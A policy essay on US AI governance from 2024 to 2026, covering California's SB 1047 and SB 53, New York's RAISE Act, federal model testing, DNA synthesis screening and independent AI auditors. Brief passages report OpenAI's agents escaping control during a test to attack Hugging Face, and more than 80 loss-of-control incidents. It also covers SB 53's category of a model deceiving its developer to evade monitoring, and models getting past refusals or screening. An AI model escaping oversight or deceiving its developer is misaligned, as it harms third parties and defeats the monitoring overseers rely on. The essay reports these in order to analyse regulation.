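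Little of this happened in the quarrel between David Sacks and Anthropic. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, a charge about motives that neither side was likely to settle with evidence. Amodei could cite the text of a law only in answer to Sacks's complaint about start-ups. Sacks and Anthropic may agree on some things. Tegmark mentioned in his debate with Ball that Sacks, too, finds the idea of people losing control to machines dystopian.

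The Forecasting Research Institute's participants tried to agree about the year 2100. They were courteous and put in far more hours than most debaters do, but their estimates barely moved. Ball and Kokotajlo, and later the two teams in Asterisk, asked what would be sensible now if nobody could settle that question, and found plenty of answers. Crawford and Collier took the same approach with their lamp.

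Tegmark also got further with Ball by proposing a specific rule than with his institute's statement. He told Ball that the institute had left the statement vague on purpose, to build support first and let experts work out the law later. The vagueness helped attract signatories as different as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. But Ball objects to AI laws mainly because of what happens when someone has to write and enforce them, so a statement that postponed those details was almost certain to put him off.

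Talking in private before publishing seems to have helped as well. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* author, mostly talked past them in a written rebuttal. They had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that evolution had never optimised the human brain for forecasting. They had meant people with training, data and computers, so they couldn't tell whether he disagreed with them. They prefer moderated conversations edited before release, because each side can ask stupid questions. They had taken part in eight to ten within a year.

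These exchanges are a small and friendly sample. Ball took part in four of them and Kokotajlo in three, so some of the success may be due to their unusual willingness to talk to opponents. The agreements were also fairly easy to sign, because none of the signatories had to pay for an audit or publish a safety case. Ball and Kokotajlo could at least cite wording in an actual bill for their whistleblower protections. The joint essay calls for independent auditors but leaves open who would choose them and what would happen if they found a model dangerous.

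## Disclosure laws: from California's SB 1047 to SB 53

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California bill that had divided Ball and Kokotajlo, on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which Ball supported. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9 and SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), by 29 to 8. Many sceptics saw a large difference between the bills, because SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of some models, whereas SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish what they are doing about safety.

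### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered some versions that other companies had fine-tuned (trained further on new data) for more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the number of operations every year, but it could not have changed the dollar figures, which would only have risen with inflation.

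The cost condition protected small companies, but it would also have exempted more models from the bill as computation got cheaper. A training run of 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million only while 10^18 operations cost more than a dollar. If that price fell to 50 cents, the same run would cost $50 million and the bill would no longer cover the model, however dangerous it was.

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol would explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown. The public would see a redacted copy, and the state's attorney general could ask for the full one. The shutdown duty applied only to training and to copies the developer controlled, so it didn't cover an open-weight model running on somebody else's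 computer.

Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision also counted if they did that much harm. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. No official would have approved releases in advance, but the attorney general could have sued a developer.

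From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and companies running large data centres would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computation to train a covered model.

The main penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the $100 million line. The state could collect it only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of rivals with similar models.

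### The critics and the amendments

Ball told 80,000 Hours that he began writing about the bill roughly the day after its first text appeared, with an article called "California's effort to strangle AI". The bill's first version relied on what Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes as a "positive safety determination". A developer would need to reasonably believe that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. Sceptics could fairly ask how anyone could believe this about modifications that nobody had yet made.

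Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, objected that SB 1047 regulated a technology instead of its applications. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that it makes little sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb. The bill did require paperwork for every covered model, but it banned the release only of dangerous ones.

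Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet dataset helped start modern AI, wrote in August 2024 that SB 1047 would punish developers for misuse they couldn't predict. She also feared that programmers would stop building on open models that a developer might have to shut down, and that university research would suffer. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in her start-up, World Labs, campaigned against the bill. The firm's chief legal officer told Wiener that "arbitrary and shifting" thresholds would burden start-ups.

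Wiener amended the bill several times. In August the legislature dropped a proposed new agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it. It also replaced the requirement of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a duty to take reasonable care, limited the main penalty to cases of harm or imminent danger, and added the $10 million condition for fine-tuning. Another change limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, which met part of Li's objection.

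Ball thought the last amendments were productive and that there was by then "a plausible case" for the bill. He stayed moderately opposed because of the compute threshold, because the liability provisions seemed premature, and because he was less sure than the supporters about exactly what the risks were. Ng, Li and Andreessen Horowitz still wanted the bill stopped.

### The supporters' case and the veto

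Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write into law the promises large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported that he also said the cost conditions would exempt most smaller start-ups, and that California had to lead because Congress was slow to regulate technology. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported him.

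In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions", without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, which is the opposite of what many sceptics recommend.

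Meeting Newsom's first objection would mean covering more models, while meeting his second would mean exempting many large ones. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That understates the ban on release and the yearly audits, but it fairly describes much of the rest and is close to what Newsom later signed.

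### The expert report

After the veto, Newsom appointed experts to study the question. Li led the work with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025 and took no position on particular bills.

The report summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that California set up a system for reporting incidents. One of its historical cases was tobacco, where companies knew about the dangers of smoking long before the public had good evidence. Li and her colleagues also argued that evidence need not come from past disasters, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do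 enormous damage without watching one explode.

They were wary of thresholds based only on a developer's size, and preferred to combine training computation with other measures. The following month, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for a threshold based on a company's research spending. SB 53 uses both computation and company size, which it measures by revenue.

### SB 53 clause by clause

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. DLA Piper (2025) notes that this threshold matches the one in President Biden's rescinded order on AI and is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have additional duties.

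SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or evading human control. The developer chooses its own safety standards but must then follow them. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

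**Reports on models.** When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. This partly addresses Ball's worry about internal use.

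Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death after a loss of control. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

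**Whistleblowers.** Developers may not punish employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that her report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

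Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, although smaller companies must also report incidents.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations |
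| Who has the heaviest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers protected | All employees, plus some contractors and advisers | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
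| Main penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Changes to the compute threshold | A state agency decides | A state agency recommends, the legislature decides |

California enacted one of Ball and Kokotajlo's four measures, **whistleblower protection**, though it covers fewer people than SB 1047 would have. The state partly adopted two others. On **new capabilities**, it regularly receives summaries of the risks from unreleased models, but the public does not. On **safety cases**, developers must summarise their risk assessments, but they can redact the summaries, don't need official approval and don't have to argue that a model is safe. California did not adopt the fourth measure, **published training goals**. Developers must list a model's intended uses, but not the principles they trained it to follow.

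### Why disclosure appeals to some sceptics

Ball and Kokotajlo called transparency "lower-downside" than other regulation. If a disclosure law turns out to be unnecessary, companies will have published some documents of little use, whereas an unnecessary ban could keep a useful model off the market. Legislators can also pass a disclosure law before they know much about the dangers, and use the disclosures to decide whether further rules are needed.

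Disclosure also doesn't give officials the power to hold back a model. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made this point from the safety side in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*: "We're not stepping in and telling [the companies] what they have to do."

SB 53 should place little extra burden on the largest developers, because most already published safety frameworks and reports on new models. Developers can keep using those reports if they contain the information the law requires. The law also stops California's cities from passing their own rules on catastrophic AI risk and lets the state accept equivalent federal incident reports, which should reassure anyone worried about duplication.

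A sceptic may wonder why California needed a law if companies already did most of this voluntarily. Transformer gives two reasons from 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. A careful company that publishes bad results may also lose customers to a rival that publishes nothing, and a legal duty to publish reduces that disadvantage.

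Ball called SB 53 "a good example of saner heads prevailing" and noted that it caused far less controversy than SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs praised some provisions for start-ups but objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI.

### Objections from both sides

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. American courts generally let the government require businesses to state plain facts, such as the terms of a service, but are more suspicious when it requires opinions on disputed subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of two California laws on these grounds. One made social media companies report how they handled content such as hate speech, and the other made online services assess whether they might expose children to harmful content.

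Much of SB 53 looks safer than those laws because a test result is a fact. But a developer could argue that California is forcing it to take a side on the disputed question of whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. That argument would be weaker against the duty to report an accident.

Another objection is that the law produces paperwork instead of safety. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety work and takes the risks seriously, told Transformer that most of their frameworks were "inadequate, barely better than nothing". SB 53 may even encourage vagueness, because a company can be fined for omitting a specific safeguard it promised but is hard to catch breaking a promise to act "as appropriate".

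Some sceptics also expect disclosure to lead to heavier rules. SB 53 gives them some evidence, because the legislature wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day need "additional legislation", and an Illinois law of 2026 already adds outside audits to similar disclosure duties. But legislators can pass a stricter bill without passing a disclosure law first, as California's did with SB 1047 in 2024, and SB 53 is much lighter than that bill. Several years of reports containing nothing alarming could also help the sceptics.

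Safety advocates have the opposite complaint, that disclosure doesn't stop anything. After the 2024 veto, Wiener said that companies building a very powerful technology "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. SB 53 changed this only slightly. A developer could publish a framework that tolerates a high risk, report honestly that its new model poses one, and release it the same day without breaking this law. The $1 million fine is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large and far less for the leading developers. Publicity may still deter a company that needs customers and investors, but the people most at risk from an engineered pandemic may have no dealings with the developer.

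### The first year of enforcement

Compliance has been uneven, as Bullock's example of xAI's cursory framework suggests. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the wording of its framework was ambiguous. A law that holds companies to rules they write themselves is likely to be weakened by such ambiguity.

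California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). His most important case so far concerns the attack on Hugging Face. He opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026, then sued the company on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

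He sued under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which the legislature didn't write for AI. The attack doesn't fit SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident well. It killed nobody and apparently caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 1047's broader definition would have included a critical failure of a developer's controls that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. But SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack, because it would have let developers use dangerous models for "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was running a test.

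Some of Bonta's accusations resemble breaches of SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 can penalise a company for breaking a policy in its published framework or for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's unfair competition law also allows suits over breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 may matter in the case. An OpenAI spokesman told CBS News that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

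The complaint says OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported any of them. The state's first anonymised summary of these reports is not due until 2027. Sceptics can point out that Bonta sued without any special AI law. Safety advocates can answer that he sued four months after the attack and was still struggling to find out what had happened. Bonta doesn't think state law is enough. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he joined attorneys general from both parties in September to ask Congress for immediate regulation of large models and their developers.

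### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York largely followed it. New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to remove the ban, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and make most of the text match California's.

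The remaining differences mostly make New York's law stricter, although it has no whistleblower protection of its own. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly receives reports, the New York office can write detailed rules. That power could let it demand better frameworks than the cursory ones California has to accept, but it also gives officials the kind of discretion that worries sceptics. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

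## Government testing and defences outside the AI companies

Under disclosure laws like California's, officials learn about a model mostly from the company that built it. A government can also test models itself and protect potential targets of AI-assisted attacks. Many sceptics favour both, because these measures leave companies free to build and release what they like.

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Ball helped to write at the White House, describes AI as a race for global dominance and tells agencies to remove rules that slow American companies down. But it also keeps a government programme for testing frontier models and calls for checks on orders of synthetic DNA. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a policy database, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government, not to private companies. This focus on government made it easier for an administration hostile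 to regulation to include safety measures.

### How a voluntary test works

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it in June 2025. CAISI is the AI industry's main contact in the federal government. It tests models for abilities that could threaten national security, but it can't order a company to do anything.

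CAISI first signs an agreement with a developer, which then gives it access to a model, often before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of helping, and a clever user may get past the refusal, so testers need to see what the model can do without its safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow tests on classified systems. CAISI shares its findings with the developer, which decides what to fix.

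In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month.

The Action Plan keeps these tests more because of rivalry than caution. American models are the most capable, so a dangerous ability found in them will probably appear in a rival country's models soon afterwards, and the government wants to know about it first. The plan also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* points out that the testing provision resembles one in the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI. Both administrations could support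 testing, despite disagreeing about regulation, because it gathers information without forbidding anything.

Sceptics also have their own reason to want good tests. A government that plans to wait for dangers to appear before it reacts has to notice them when they do.

CAISI is poorly equipped for this. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). That would pay for 50 people at $200,000 each, with nothing left for computers. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

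The administration has since renamed it again, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence", and is moving it closer to the president. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress inconvenient findings, while others hope that the president's attention will bring more money. Secrecy is already hurting the tests' credibility. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finished its rules for voluntary testing in August but had not released them.

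### When a test becomes a gate

Sceptics mostly accept government tests that leave the developer free to release the model whatever the result, but they regard a test as a licence if the developer has to wait for officials' permission.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, and again before releasing substantially modified versions. The agency would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take another 30. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

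The bill lets a developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline. This protects companies from an official who never answers, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through unexamined. Sixty days is also a long wait if Ball is right that a new model has only a few months before competitors catch up.

Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight, and that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. Under a voluntary system, the developer most in need of a test can refuse one. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to provide access for testing while leaving release decisions to them. A sceptic who accepts SB 53 would have little reason to object to the test itself. They would more likely object, as Sacks reportedly did in May, that officials who get access will later want a veto.

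### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

The man in the earlier example, who wants to grow a virus with a chatbot's help, also needs physical material. Companies sell custom DNA online, mostly to researchers working on vaccines, drugs and basic science. Screening is meant to stop these companies from selling him the parts of a pathogen.

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how DNA synthesis providers screen orders. A customer sends the provider a DNA sequence. The provider compares it with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks whether the customer looks suspicious. A match doesn't prove bad intent, because a scientist may have a good reason to order part of a smallpox gene. The provider then ships the order, delays it while asking questions, or refuses it.

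Many large DNA synthesis providers have voluntarily screened orders and customers since they formed an industry consortium in 2009. The Action Plan proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy only from providers that screen sequences and verify customers, and enforcing the rule instead of relying on providers' assurances. It also proposed that providers share data about suspicious customers, so that a customer refused by one company could not simply order from another.

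An executive order had already set a deadline for new screening rules in the summer of 2025. The White House issued them on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and they take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what they require:

- Recipients of federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
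- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- NIST will set the standards and try to get dangerous orders past the suppliers.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

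The policy's largest gap is its exclusion of privately funded buyers. The man growing a virus is unlikely to have a federal grant, so he could look for a supplier that serves only private customers and doesn't screen. A later president could also withdraw the policy, and NIST's work on it depends on money that Congress may not provide.

Buyers could also avoid American screening rules by ordering from foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA providers at about 34%. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign companies that want American customers may have to adopt American standards. Companies that sell only in their own countries would not have to do so.

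AI may also help people design sequences that screening software doesn't recognise. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that software missed some proteins that AI had redesigned, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers worked only on computers and didn't show that the proteins would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the study appeared. Such fixes will need continued funding. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends using AI in screening because checking orders against lists gives uneven results.

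*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets targets of more than 80% of providers screening orders by 2030 and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if 80% of providers screen and 90% of those catch a dangerous order, a buyer who picks a provider at random has a 28% chance of getting the sequence. If refusals have no consequences and the buyer tries three providers, the chance rises to about 63%. If the first refusal leads the FBI to intervene, it stays at 28%, so reporting suspicious orders may matter as much as improving the screening software.

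Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend nucleic acid synthesis screening to private buyers. In June 2026 the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation organised an open letter asking for a mandatory rule, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories of the letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, include Ball, Crawford and Kapoor as well as Altman and Amodei. They disagree about AI but write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

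The letter asks for a rule that applies before any harm occurs, with no exemption for small companies, and invites states to act. Major synthesis companies support legislation, and they would benefit if it raised costs for rivals that don't screen. When Anthropic took a similar position, Sacks saw it as regulatory capture. Sceptics who signed evidently think a rule can be worth having even if it suits the companies that ask for it. They can also say that DNA screening is a well-understood technique with a narrow purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes another point they can use, which is that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers.

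### Speeding up the defenders

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a general case for this kind of policy in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has mostly made people better off, but thought its direction matters as well as its speed. He proposed "d/acc", in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" mainly for defence, though also for decentralisation and democracy. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software.

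Buterin also had a political reason, which should appeal to Ball. He argued that frightened people turn to a powerful authority for protection when attack is easy, and that they have less need of one if they can protect themselves.

Defence is harder to favour in computer security, because attackers and defenders can use the same model. If a model finds a flaw in software that a thousand hospitals use, the software's maker can use the discovery to write a fix, and a criminal can use it to steal patients' records.

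The maker can search its own code before anybody else sees it, and a single fix protects every hospital that installs it. But the criminal needs only one hospital that hasn't installed the fix, and he can study the fix to find the flaw. Better models will therefore probably help people defending a web browser that updates itself, and people attacking an old hospital scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

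A d/acc policy would give defenders a head start and help them use it. Anthropic tried to provide a head start when it offered Mythos 5 to selected partners. Using it takes people and money, and Gottheimer wants Congress to give more of both to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect hospitals, water systems and power grids. But somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and that can produce the exclusive access Ball fears. In July 2026, an American model's guardrails hindered Hugging Face even though it was clearly a defender.

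### Whether defences can arrive in time

These defences are useful under many forecasts. Hospitals need secure software even if AI stops improving, and screening DNA orders would hinder someone trying to make a virus whether he learned his biology from a chatbot or a library. Legislators can also adopt these defences without defining frontier AI or picking a compute threshold. Screening would help even if the model came from a start-up too small for Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule to cover, because anyone who used it to make a virus would still have to order DNA.

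Safety advocates worry that the defences will come too late. The new screening rules will take full effect eighteen years after the industry began screening voluntarily, and private buyers will still be exempt unless Congress acts. The AI Futures Project thinks AI could start improving itself at about the time the rules take full effect. Laws on AI developers are slow too, as sceptics can reply, but a law that delays a dangerous model gives defenders more time, while a slow defence programme leaves them exposed. Buterin came to accept part of this argument. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he worried that defences might not be ready if superintelligence was only a few years away, and he considered liability rules and, if those weren't enough, a temporary worldwide cut in computing power.

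Loss of control is a harder problem for this approach. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* reports that both teams agree people can control today's AI systems by means other than alignment, such as limiting what the systems can access. The *AI 2027* team expects those methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

Government tests might give some warning, but testing is itself risky, as shown when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. DNA screening would still hinder an uncontrolled AI trying to obtain a pathogen, because the AI would have to pass as a legitimate customer. Screening would not help against an AI that a government had already put in charge of its weapons, the scenario Wiblin raised with Ball.

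## Independent auditors under public supervision

CAISI, the federal government's testing centre, can't match the salaries that AI companies pay. Since 2025 Ball has argued that private auditors should check the companies, while government approves and supervises the auditors. The usual term for such an auditor is an independent verification organisation (IVO). Several AI companies and many safety advocates like the idea. Sceptics are divided, and David Sacks has attacked a related plan as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

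### Ball's 2025 framework

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball describes a system that would work like this:

1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private governance bodies. Applicants have to show technical and legal expertise, and independence from the AI industry.
2. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards.
3. A developer that wants a certificate chooses a body, which audits it once a year.
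4. Nobody can sue a certified developer in tort over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The body can withdraw the certificate of a developer that breaks its standards.
6. The commission audits the bodies, and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations.

If the man in the earlier example grew his virus with the help of a certified developer's chatbot, his victims couldn't sue the developer for ordinary carelessness. They could sue if the developer's own agents had escaped and caused the harm, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face, because the protection covers only misuse by other people.

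Ball wants several bodies because he thinks nobody yet knows how to govern advanced AI well. One might specialise in open-weight models, and another might use AI agents to monitor developers automatically. A body that made its rules needlessly complicated would lose customers. The commission would judge each body's competence but have no general power to write rules, so officials would have less room to impose their own views.

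Much of this comes from "regulatory markets", an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose essay provoked Sacks in 2025. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield propose that governments decide what regulation must achieve and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private firms. They concede in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that such markets won't work in all circumstances.

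Ball made the system voluntary. He also let the private bodies start work before government sets a target, though legislators could add one later, such as a limit on injuries. Legislators therefore don't have to define safety before they understand it, but the commission has less basis for judging whether a body is doing its job.

### From certificates to audits of whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, describes what a serious audit would involve. Ball, Weil and Ramakrishnan are among its many authors, though they may not each agree with every claim. Auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, including the internals of models and records of safety decisions. They would look for four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would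 also examine models that only the company's staff use.

The paper grades audits on four levels, according to how much confidence they justify. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends soon for the leading companies, they see more confidential information and examine more of the company. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, so for now a company with a certificate could still be deceiving its auditors.

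Ball returned to the subject in June 2026, after the government had suspended Claude Fable 5. *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposed that auditors check whether each company follows its published safety framework and how it manages AI systems that help build their successors.

He already preferred regulating companies to regulating models in 2025, but he now relies less on protection from lawsuits. Government could make certification compulsory for the largest developers, or reward it with legal protection or public contracts. He expects that even if it did neither, uncertified developers would struggle to find insurance or sell to banks and other regulated businesses.

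Ball prefers private auditors to government officials because private firms could pay experts more and buy computing power faster. He expects AI auditing to need new methods, such as continuous checks by other AI systems, and doesn't think a government agency would invent them. He also hopes foreign governments would trust a private body more than an American government agency, which might reduce the burden of foreign regulation on American companies.

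Google published a white paper with a similar plan that month. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, summarises it in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026). An industry-backed organisation overseen by the federal government would set standards for the most advanced models and verify voluntary audits. Google suggests a single body, whereas Ball wanted several with competing standards.

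In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would also test models itself. The leading AI companies would pay for it, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Fortune (2026) compares it to FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

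### What the new laws require

California's SB 813 at first closely resembled Ball's framework. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, where Ball has held a fellowship, as the bill's source. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records an early version in which the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify developers. Courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise.

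Legislators removed that presumption before Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit. If a developer chooses to have one and is later sued, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A state agency has until January 2028 to decide how auditors qualify as IVOs and how to suspend bad ones. IVOs may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

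CIO Dive (2026) reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. According to LegiList's summary, one version of the bill addressed auditors who had worked for the audited company in the previous 12 months.

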